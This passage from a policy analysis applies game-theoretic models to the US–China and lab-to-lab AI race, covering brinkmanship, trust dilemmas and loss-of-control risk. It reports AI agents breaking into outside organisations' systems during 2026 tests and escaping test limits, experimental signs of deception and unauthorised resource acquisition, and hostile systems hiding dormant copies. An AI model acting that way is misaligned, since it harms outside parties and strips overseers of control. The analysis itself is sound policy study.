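The models differ in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, a side chooses between deploying AGI and letting its rival deploy it, and both sides are exposed to a catastrophe either way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm at the ceiling chooses between continuing and stopping, and its rival will stop if it does. Only continuing exposes the firm to more danger, so a higher hazard makes stopping more attractive.

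If the rival won't stop when the firm does, Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to much the same result as Tan's. In the example with a hazard of 100% a year, a firm whose rival never stops gets about 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping. If the hazard were ten times higher, both options would be worth about 0.1, but racing would still be slightly better. No hazard is high enough to make stopping the better option. Tan's race therefore resembles the case in which neither side trusts the other.

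Tan gives a reason to take that case seriously. In ordinary technology races, rivals may all wait if they face enough uncertainty, because a firm that waits avoids the losses from a failure. He argues that this benefit disappears when a failure would be a catastrophe for everyone. But his argument assumes that the rival will go ahead, and evidence that the rival had stopped would count against that assumption.

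The models also assume different endings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance gradually, so each has time to notice when another stops and respond. In Tan's, the sides face a single decisive deployment. If the last step to AGI were sudden and gave its owner lasting dominance, a rival's restraint up to that point would offer little reassurance, and Tan's assumption would be more reasonable.

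"Danger" also means something different in each model. Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, while Tan's result concerns how bad it would be. A more likely disaster weakens the incentive to deploy in Tan's model too.

### A trust dilemma between states

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about governments from the same assumptions that are usually used to justify racing. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and say that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

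To win the race, a state would have to avoid three dangers. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A decisive advantage would also require capabilities to grow very quickly, which is when developers would find it hardest to keep control. Even a system under full control would give whoever ran it enough power to overthrow their own country's government.

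They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the kind of coordination game that appears in the RAND model when the shared cost is high. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their table seems to print these last two payoffs the wrong way round, since otherwise holding back would be better whatever the rival did.)

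With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that even far from perfect verification could make an agreement possible. But the 11% threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than victory. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back.

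Their own example shows how demanding the condition can be. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. To change that decision, an agreement would have to make the United States more than 90% confident that China would hold back.

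Katzke and Futerman reply that building superintelligence risks war or a coup as well as loss of control. If the chance of war or a coup were 15%, the total risk would be about 25%, and holding back would be better even with a 20% chance of a Chinese project. The argument for a trust dilemma is therefore much stronger if we accept all three dangers than if we consider only loss of control.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman cite this work and think an agreement on AI in general would probably fail for the same reason. They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They admit that inspectors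 would find such a project harder to identify if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Superintelligence may also be hard to separate from other AI, because the same laboratories and data centres could produce both commercial systems and the first superintelligence.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each country's own interests. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that wins after pausing is certain to keep control of its superintelligence, while one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control lowers each country's payoff by C.

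Suppose the countries are equally capable and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. If technological uncertainty is low, the formulas imply that a country racing against a paused rival has an 82% chance of winning. The table shows one country's expected payoff for three values of C.

| This country | Rival | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
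| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When C is 5, each does best by matching the other, as in a trust dilemma. When C is 10, each does better by pausing, even if its rival races. The best strategy changes when C is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9, so in this example a mutual pause becomes stable once a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

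A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A large gap between the countries can make restraint harder. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause and the laggard would race, because the laggard would otherwise have little chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

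The main weakness is that when both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, only more safely. A pause is therefore not really a moratorium, which is why mutual restraint is worth 0.50 to each country and a country that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning.

Suppose instead that nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual pause, that this is worth 0.50 to each country, and that a country racing alone is sure to win. Mutual restraint is then stable only when C is above about 2.3. However large C was, a country would never pause while its rival raced, because it would expect −0.15C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing. The cost of catastrophe cancels out, as in Tan's model. A genuine moratorium would therefore always depend on each country trusting the other to pause.

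Roussel and colleagues also argue that people see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but it doesn't show that governments now consider losing control worse than losing the race. Roussel and colleagues also cite the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

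### How dangerous the race has to be

An argument posted on an online forum in August 2026 asks what probability of disaster would turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a game where mutual restraint is stable. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability *p* of disaster, which is worth D to both. Otherwise the builder gets W. If the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − *p*)W + *p*D. Holding back is better when

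*p* > W/(W − D)

This is the same as the formula for critical risk when giving way is worth 0, so with W at 1 and D at −9 the threshold is again 10%. Here the threshold is the level of danger above which a side can keep an agreement. If disaster were 99 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold would be 1%.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but fear of defeat can still be an obstacle to an agreement, because the worse defeat would be, the more each side must trust the other to hold back. Suppose losing is worth −1 and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. When the danger is 11%, just above the threshold, a side should hold back only if it is about 90% confident that its rival will. At a danger of 20% it needs 44% confidence, and at 50% only 11%. If losing were worth −2, the confidence needed at a danger of 20% would rise from 44%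 to 55%.

A leader's values could also move the threshold. Someone who hoped that superintelligence would bring an enormously long life, or let their values shape the whole future, might consider victory as good as disaster is bad. The threshold would then be 50%.

The hardest condition to meet may be that both sides must believe the danger is above their own threshold. With the payoffs of 1, 0 and −9, if one government puts the danger at 20% and the other at 5%, the first would keep an agreement that the second would want to break. More trust would not help, because the second government would prefer to build even if it were certain the first had stopped.

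## Whether the danger rises by degrees and both sides see it

Brinkmanship can work in the AI race only if the danger grows gradually, like a slope rather than a cliff edge, and both sides know enough about it to see it growing.

### A line that both sides can see

Suppose AI stays harmless through 99 steps of progress, and the hundredth is certain to cause a loss of control. If both sides know this, the first 99 steps create no shared danger that either could use to frighten its rival. With the earlier payoffs, a side that took the hundredth step would lose 9, so its rival has no reason to believe it would do so.

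A line that both sides can see also makes it easier to stop. Suppose each further step is worth 0.15 to the side that takes it and sets its rival back 0.1. Just short of the line, another step would also bring disaster, a loss of 9 for each side, so neither takes it. Now suppose the step carries only a 1% chance of disaster, an average loss of 0.09 for each side. This turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side gains 0.06 by taking the step whatever its rival does, but each loses 0.13 if both take one.

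*Socio-Political Feedback on the Path to Net Zero* (2022) cites climate research by Barrett and Dannenberg in which uncertainty about a catastrophe determines whether countries face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. This supports the view that AI rivals would stop together if both could see where catastrophe begins.

Even a visible line creates some risk if developers cannot control how far each training run advances a system. Suppose the line is at step 100 and a run advances the system by one to five steps, with equal probability. A run that starts at step 94 is safe, but one that starts at step 95 has a 20% chance of reaching the line. A side with a critical risk of 10% would not start that run, even if it was sure its rival would then yield. The risk rises from zero to more than that side will accept in a single step, which leaves no room for brinkmanship.

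### A line in an unknown place

If nobody knows where the line is, every step carries some risk. Suppose the line is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps. The first step then has a 1% chance of crossing it. After 50 safe steps, the line must be at one of the remaining 50, so the next step has a 2% chance of crossing it. After 90 safe steps, only ten remain and the chance is 10%. The change from harmless to catastrophic is still sudden, but the danger both sides face grows gradually.

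A different belief about the line can make the hazard constant. Suppose the probability that the line lies more than *x* steps away is e^(−λ*x*), an exponential distribution. The chance that the next step crosses it is then 1 − e^(−λ), however far the sides have already gone. If λ is 0.02, the chance is about 2% at every step, and a long run of safe steps doesn't change the estimate for the next step.

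These beliefs affect how long a contest lasts. In the earlier example of ten small steps, a side that gave its rival a 20% chance of yielding after each step would accept a 2% hazard indefinitely and, by the same formula, any hazard up to about 2.2%. If the line is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps, the hazard reaches that level after 54 safe steps, and the side gives way. A rising hazard can therefore end a contest even if neither side changes its mind about the other. But if the rival never yields, the two sides will by then have run a 54% chance of crossing the line.

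The pressure also depends on neither side knowing where the line lies. Suppose one developer has a reliable test for this, and its rival knows about the test. If the developer takes another step, the rival can infer that the step is safe and has no reason to give way. If the test is secret, the rival may yield to a danger that does not exist. The pressure therefore depends more on what the two sides know than on whether the change is sudden.

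### How the danger of losing control grows

Some analysts expect the danger to grow gradually. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that loss of control will most likely emerge as models gain influence over social life, the economy and decision-making. They propose warning levels from 0 to 5, based on a method intelligence agencies use to detect threats. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in deployed systems, and at level 3 these form a consistent pattern. At level 4, incidents are widespread and harm is measurable, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. *AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that all seven of its chosen warning signs, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, had already appeared in experiments or in use.

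Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They place twelve scenarios from the literature on these scales, using economic damage as a rough measure, and warn that the boundaries are not exact. The scales describe how bad an incident is, but not whether minor incidents make a catastrophe more likely.

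Brinkmanship needs a chance of disaster that rises gradually, which is different from a disaster that happens gradually. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes cases of the second kind, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or can no longer agree to switch it off. Such a disaster might not happen on any particular day.

Such a slow loss could still put pressure on a rival. Schelling thought a 1% weekly risk of disaster was somewhat like suffering 1% of the disaster's damage every week. But a rival has to notice the damage before it will concede anything to end it, and people who find AI useful may not see their growing dependence as damage.

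Another process that Stix and colleagues describe fits brinkmanship better. They expect AI systems to gain more capabilities, resources and permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control. The trigger might be a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction. Chance would determine when it occurred, but the vulnerability would grow gradually. Schelling similarly compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of a general war rising as the enemy moved from one wire to the next.

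The danger might also stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by sabotage. They suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line, because humans would then oversee very little of the work and could more easily lose control. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point. A rival would have little reason to yield before the line is crossed, and perhaps not much time to agree on terms afterward.

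Even this line may be hard to recognise. IAPS calls it "quite fuzzy and continuous" and points out that a country could add computing power so gradually that its rival never saw a clear reason to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too, since no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. A vague line suits brinkmanship but makes it harder for two sides to agree on where to stop.

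In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. Under a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, which Stix and colleagues quote, loss of control includes any system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, so the break-ins would seem to qualify. They do not appear to meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

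The incidents are also hard to place on the warning scale. They began in tests, which suggests a low level, but they affected outside organisations, which suggests a higher one. They show that AI systems can escape some of their limits without causing a catastrophe. We would expect this if the danger rose gradually, but it could also happen if the danger jumped sharply at some later point.

Mazarr predicted a long chain of alarming moments, some of which would involve loss of control. He thinks resilience suits such dangers better than brinkmanship does. This may be good advice for governments, but a danger that accumulates gradually also makes brinkmanship possible.

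### Danger that remains after a stop

If the only danger is a hidden line, both sides are safe as soon as they stop moving towards it. In a state of vulnerability, stopping is not enough, because systems already in use could fail on any day. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions could happen even if researchers learned to align AI perfectly. Society would then need testing, monitoring and emergency plans for as long as it used the systems.

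Shutting down a dangerous system might not end the danger either. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. If people relaxed their containment measures before removing those copies, they would face the same danger again.

A concession is worth less if some danger remains after it. Suppose continued competition carries a 2% risk of disaster a year, or 18% over ten years. A side that would lose 9 in a disaster should be willing to give up about 1.6 to avoid that ten-year risk. That is more than it has at stake in the dispute, since prevailing is worth only 1 more to it than giving way. But if existing systems still carried a 1.5% risk each year after both sides stopped, the ten-year risk would fall only to 14%, and the side should give up no more than about 0.4.

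The concessions that matter may also change. When most of the danger comes from existing systems, help with controlling them could be worth more to a rival than a promise not to build new ones. A government that had already released a dangerous system might be unable to offer any relief, because it could no longer recall every copy.

Schelling also thought the rival must be able to comply quickly enough to keep the total risk bearable. A 1% weekly risk adds up to about 4% over four weeks and 41% over a year. The Soviet Union could turn its ships around within hours, but a government might need months to negotiate and set up inspections of data centres.

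### A rival that is not afraid

Whether a threat works depends on how much danger the rival believes it faces. Suppose side B will tolerate a risk of up to 5%, its critical risk, and continued competition would carry a 10% risk if the danger of losing control is real. B should give way only if it thinks the danger is more likely than not to be real. If it puts that chance at 30%, it sees a total risk of 3% and holds out.

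Experience may drive the two sides' beliefs further apart, even if both reason correctly from their initial beliefs. Suppose a worried government is certain that a line lies somewhere in the next 100 steps, while a sceptical government thinks there is an even chance that no line exists. The worried government initially puts the chance that the next step crosses the line at 1%, and the sceptical one puts it at 0.5%. After 90 safe steps, the worried government's estimate has risen to 10%, but the sceptical government's is only 0.9%, because it now believes there is probably no line.

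A government that is sceptical of the danger may frighten its rival without meaning to when it presses ahead. But because it doesn't see its progress as a threat, it makes no demand and doesn't say what would persuade it to stop, so the rival may be ready to concede something and not know what to offer. A worried government cannot coerce a sceptical one, and would itself face the danger it created by trying.

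A state that wanted to use the danger as leverage would first have to convince its rival that the danger was real. IAPS suggests that those who prefer deterrence by sabotage to an American race could try to raise China's concern about the risks of racing. But a government may dismiss such warnings as a trick to slow it down, especially if the rival giving them continues its own programme.

Beliefs about AI differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disagreement among experts, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a gap between policymakers and the people who develop or study AI. Developers and researchers work on the details of loss of control, while policymakers often don't know what the term means. Two crisis simulations run by Tkeshelashvili's institute in 2025 pointed to the same gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case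 should be enough to make loss of control a national priority, but a government with a critical risk of 10% might still accept that chance.

Developers' plans are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja consider fully automating AI research especially dangerous, and they say that most leading AI companies intend to do it. The companies may think they can do it safely, or they may be willing to accept the risk. The difference matters because only a company that saw the danger could be practising brinkmanship, but an outside government would find it hard to tell which was true.

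American and Chinese leaders also seem to see the competition differently. Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a more gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. IAPS adds that a larger share of influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

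This is only indirect evidence about fear of losing control, because most of it concerns who will win and how soon. But a government that doubts current methods can produce superintelligence has less reason to fear losing control of it, so American progress should put less pressure on Beijing than many Americans would expect. Chinese leaders could change their minds. In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, though that would be fear of American dominance rather than of losing control of the technology.

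### Seeing what the other side has built

Secret progress puts no pressure on a rival. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts AI with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more evidence. The first superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and people might take some time to recognise it.

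AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why AI progress is hard to track. Governments can watch for chips and data centres, but better algorithms or training data may matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. There are many laboratories to watch, and progress could come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

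The article mainly warns that such mistakes could lead to sabotage. A country might see its rival stockpiling chips and attack, when the rival was only building a national cloud computing service. Under brinkmanship, a similar mistake might lead a country to make concessions over an advance that never happened. If it missed a real advance by its rival, both sides would bear the extra danger, but the rival would gain no bargaining power.

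A government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its best systems, but one that wants to use them as a threat has to reveal them. It could release a model or privately show its rival test results, though either might help the rival catch up or choose a target.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this kind of ambiguity the main danger of the race. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, she draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. When states cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, they tend to assume the worst. Kreps argues that this uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She thinks a faster and more open path to AGI could be safer because it would shorten the period in which states might misjudge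 each other, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how others would react in a crisis.

Her argument concerns uncertainty about a rival's capabilities and intentions. Openness could reduce that uncertainty and let each side see the other's dangerous steps more clearly. It wouldn't show which step might make developers lose control, because they don't know that themselves. Openness could therefore help two rivals stop together, but it could also help one of them use the danger to pressure the other.

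The case for speed depends on how much safety developers would give up for it. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. They used to hold back some models for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically described outside testing lasting only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better safety procedures explain part of this change.

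Suppose ten more steps each carry a 2% risk of losing control, and each year carries a 1% risk that one side misreads the other and starts a war. If the steps take ten years, the risk of losing control is 18% and the risk of war is about 10%. If they take two years, the risk of war falls to 2%. But if hurrying raises the risk of each step to 3%, the risk of losing control rises to 26%, an increase that slightly outweighs the drop in the risk of war.

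Kreps assumes that governments would be able to see each other's test results and the scale of training. She recognises that each government may prefer secrecy, because being open while its rival is not could put it at a disadvantage. She suggests starting with small steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use. This tracking might reveal a huge training run but could easily miss an advance like DeepSeek's, which relied partly on better algorithms.

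### Observations that would settle the matter

If the danger rises gradually, incidents should become more common and harder to contain as AI systems improve, and we should pass through the middle levels of the warning scale over several generations of models. Researchers would have to adjust for how much people use AI, since ten times as many agents would cause more incidents even if each agent was no more dangerous. A jump from isolated incidents to a failure that nobody could correct would be evidence of a sharp line, but by then it would be too late to bargain.

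A long pause in development would help show how much danger remains after a stop. If serious incidents continued at the same rate while people used existing systems as before, an agreement to stop would do little to reduce the danger immediately. If incidents became rarer, the cause might be the pause, or people might have learned to use existing systems more safely.

American and Chinese specialists could separately test the same system and estimate the chance of a serious failure. Similar estimates would suggest that the two sides see roughly the same danger. A large gap would matter most if each government agreed with its own specialists, because the less worried government would then have little reason to give way.

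Finally, intelligence records could show whether governments learn of a rival's major advances before the public does. If they usually find out from the announcement, unreleased systems put little pressure on them. If they find out earlier, the records might also show whether the news changed what they were willing to offer.

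## Whether AI progress can carry a threat

AI progress may be a poor way to threaten anyone, even if the danger grows gradually and both governments see it growing. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba brought the United States no benefit in itself, so Soviet leaders could see that its purpose was pressure. It came with a definite demand, which Khrushchev could meet by shipping the missiles home. Both leaders also commanded, however imperfectly, the forces that created the danger. AI progress differs on each of these points.

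### Progress that pays for itself

A developer gains from a better model even if no rival concedes anything, because it can sell the model or use it in research. The earlier calculation of ten small steps left this gain out. Call it *b*, on the scale where prevailing is worth 1 more than giving way and disaster costs 9. If a side receives *b* whenever a step passes safely, a step with hazard *h* is worth taking if

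(1 − *h*)(*q* + *b*) ≥ 9*h*

where *q* is again the chance that the rival then yields. With a hazard of 2% and a private gain of 0.19, the left side is 0.186 even when *q* is zero, and the right side is 0.18. The step pays even if the rival never yields.

The table shows how likely the rival must be to yield before a step is worth taking.

| Hazard of the step | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.19 | *b* = 0.5 |
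|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 47% | 28% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

If a step is worth taking even without a concession, taking it doesn't show how long a side will hold out. A government would let its laboratories take the step whether it planned to give way next month or never. At most, the rival learns that the other side doesn't dread disaster far more than the rival had assumed. A side that would lose 20 in a disaster, for example, would still need a 22% chance of a concession before it took the step with a 2% risk of disaster.

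The best reply is that danger can put pressure on a rival without revealing anyone's resolve. If a side profits from every step, its rival can be sure that it will continue, so the threat is more credible than most. But a compellent threat also needs a believable promise to stop if the rival complies. When *b* is 0.5, a side gives up about 0.31 each time it forgoes a 2% step. A single concession worth 1 would compensate it for about three forgone steps, but once it had the concession, it would do better to start again. The rival would therefore have to offer a benefit that lasted only as long as the pause.

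A step can still reveal resolve if it is too dangerous to take for profit alone. That happens when the hazard exceeds *b*/(9 + *b*), a threshold of about 2.1% when *b* is 0.19 and 5.3% when *b* is 0.5. To read the signal, the rival needs a fair idea of both the hazard and the gain, *b*. If it thinks the gain is 0.5 when it is really 0.19, it will mistake a 5% step for one taken for profit alone.

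The gain from AI is probably large enough to cause this confusion. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump was open to reasonable regulation in November, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A Chinese official who heard this would expect American laboratories to keep advancing AI whether or not Washington wanted anything from Beijing.

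If progress is profitable, a developer that stops gives up profit, so stopping may reveal more than continuing. When *b* is 0.5, a side that expects no concession would skip a 2% step only if it put the loss from disaster above about 24. A side that put the loss at 9 would skip the step only if it thought the hazard was above 5.3%. A pause therefore shows that a developer fears disaster or has some other reason to stop, such as a loss that it alone would bear. It doesn't show that the developer would run a risk to win a dispute.

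### A demand that the rival can grant

A threat works only if the rival knows what would end it. "Slow down" is a poor demand because the two sides could not easily agree on what counts as slow. If the side making the threat can't tell whether its rival has complied, it may keep up the pressure even after the rival concedes.

This makes the rival more stubborn. In the earlier examples, side B gets 0.5 by giving way and has a critical risk of 5%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A fails to recognise B's concession and continues, which exposes both to a further 10% risk of disaster. Giving way is then worth only about 0.22 to B, and B's critical risk rises to nearly 8%. B will accept more risk than before because giving way no longer reliably ends the danger.

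Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a clear demand is hard to find. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few uses, but armed forces and businesses often use the same AI throughout their work. Inspecting AI would therefore expose economic secrets as well as military ones.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest a narrower demand. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that made military AI distinguishable from civilian AI through verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have reasons to join, since members could charge governments more and keep access to lucrative markets. A rival could grant this demand without giving up AI. But the arrangement would do little about loss of control, because a laboratory could lose control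 of a system clearly labelled as civilian.

Access to chips is the most concrete thing either government can offer. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Washington could reverse a rule like this in a day, and Beijing would notice immediately.

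Trump doubts how much the United States can gain by offering chips as a concession. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as wanting to sell China only older chips and being willing to sell none, though he warned that China would then make its own. If he is right, the concession loses value as Chinese chipmaking improves.

The two governments have so far discussed much smaller demands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A government can grant requests like these without giving up much, so it hardly needs to be threatened into agreeing.

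Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. A reason he gives in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* is that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government with that belief would give up a lot by accepting a limit that froze the gap.

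### Stepping back when the knowledge remains

A government can halt a training run, but its researchers keep what they have learned. A side that backs down could rejoin the race later, so its rival may doubt that the concession means much.

The same was true in 1962. The Soviet Union still knew how to build missiles after it removed them from Cuba, and it could have sent them back. Brinkmanship requires only that a side can stop adding to the danger. The important difference is that a return would be harder to detect with AI. American aircraft would probably have found new missile sites, whereas a laboratory could restart a training run inside a data centre already in use for ordinary work.

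Lasting knowledge also lowers the stakes. If the loser can return later, victory is worth less and defeat is less damaging. Suppose the value of victory falls from 1 to 0.8 and the value of giving way rises from 0 to 0.2. Each side's critical risk then falls from 10% to about 6%. Both sides have less reason to run risks, but they can also expect less from a threat.

Bessent told CNBC that any attack using AI comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If Washington accepts this argument, a Chinese promise to stop developing new models would not remove America's reason to keep developing its own, because existing Chinese models would remain. China could reason the same way about American models.

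Bessent's factual claim is wrong, since American models have been involved in attacks too. Agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and VOA reports that Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. But his argument does not depend on which country built the attacking model. As long as dangerous systems are in circulation, a government can call further progress self-defence, which makes stepping back harder to justify at home.

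### When firms take the risks and governments negotiate

Companies decide which systems to train and when to release them, while governments negotiate with foreign rivals. A risky advance may therefore reflect the company's attitude to danger, not its government's. Suppose a company counts a disaster as a loss of 4, because it ignores much of the harm to other people, while its government counts it as 9. With a private gain of 0.19, the company would accept up to a 4.5% chance of disaster for profit alone, while the government would accept only about 2.1%. A foreign rival that treated the company's step as a government threat would overestimate the government's willingness to take risks.

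Schelling's theory suggests a reply, because it requires that the side making the threat not fully control the outcome. A president who cannot predict what a private laboratory will do next is somewhat like the owner of Schelling's black box. If the laboratory's next model might escape control, the president does not have to choose disaster for the threat to be real.

But the owner of the black box can switch it off when the rival complies, while a government may not be able to stop its companies. Suppose three laboratories are equally advanced and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying an order to stop. If one laboratory is enough to keep the danger going, the rival's concession has only about a 51% chance of ending it, because all three must obey.

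Governments also lack the information to fine-tune the risk as Powell's defender does, because they have to wait for companies to report accidents. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

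Washington has some power over its companies. It can restrict chip exports, and Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such measures change how fast companies can grow over months or years, but they are much less useful for quickly ending a particular danger in return for a concession. Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel would include the companies in the agreement, so at least some of the promises would come from the people creating the risk.

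A government that ran its own AI project, or had legal power to start and stop training at private laboratories, would fit Schelling's theory much better. It would also find it harder to claim that events were beyond its control.

### What laboratories did in 2026

Laboratories' conduct in 2026 gives little sign that any of them used danger as leverage. When the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January that they would favour a pause if everyone joined, they made no demands or threats. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic later said an enforceable agreement with rivals would be very hard to achieve. The statements fit the view that rivals would stop together if they could trust each other, but they are weak evidence for it. A firm that wanted only to win could safely say the same thing, because it would not expect its rivals to accept. Both firms kept developing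 AI, so in practice they continued to bear the risk in order to compete.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy is more informative because it covers what the company would do if others do not join. It makes a pause depend on Anthropic's lead, so the company would carry on if its lead were too small. This is close to what Tan expects in a race for a prize, where only a leader with time to spare can stop to work on safety. Anthropic accepts the risk to stay competitive, not to win concessions from a rival.

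If two evenly matched firms both followed this policy, neither would stop, even if each would prefer that both did. They could stop only by agreeing to do so at the same time or by changing the condition from "if we are ahead" to "if you stop too".

OpenAI behaved differently after its agents had broken out of their tests. It paused some of its training without making the pause depend on what other companies did. None of the three views predicts this very well. In a pure race, a firm that pauses loses ground and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. In brinkmanship, it would give up pressure on its rivals and get nothing in return. If the problem was coordination, it would normally want some assurance that others would follow.

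The most likely explanation is that part of the danger fell on OpenAI alone. A company whose agents attack outsiders may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, whatever its competitors do. These consequences do not cancel out as a shared catastrophe does in Tan's model, so they can make a firm stop even when it expects its rivals to continue. If so, the pauses are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a danger that everyone shared equally. They do show that a leading laboratory can stop training for a time when it has reason to, which is relevant to whether any competitor can back down.

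In September, Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed. Both rivals publicly favoured a more careful pace, whereas a firm practising brinkmanship would have wanted to appear less worried than its competitor. But firms can agree in public without slowing down, and the exchange would be stronger evidence of restraint if outsiders could check that either firm had slowed down because the other had.

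In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that people would struggle to control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither was treating AI progress as a bargaining chip. Wang expressed fear while working for a company in the race, and Ansari wanted the United States to stop without asking China for anything in return.

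### What Washington and Beijing did

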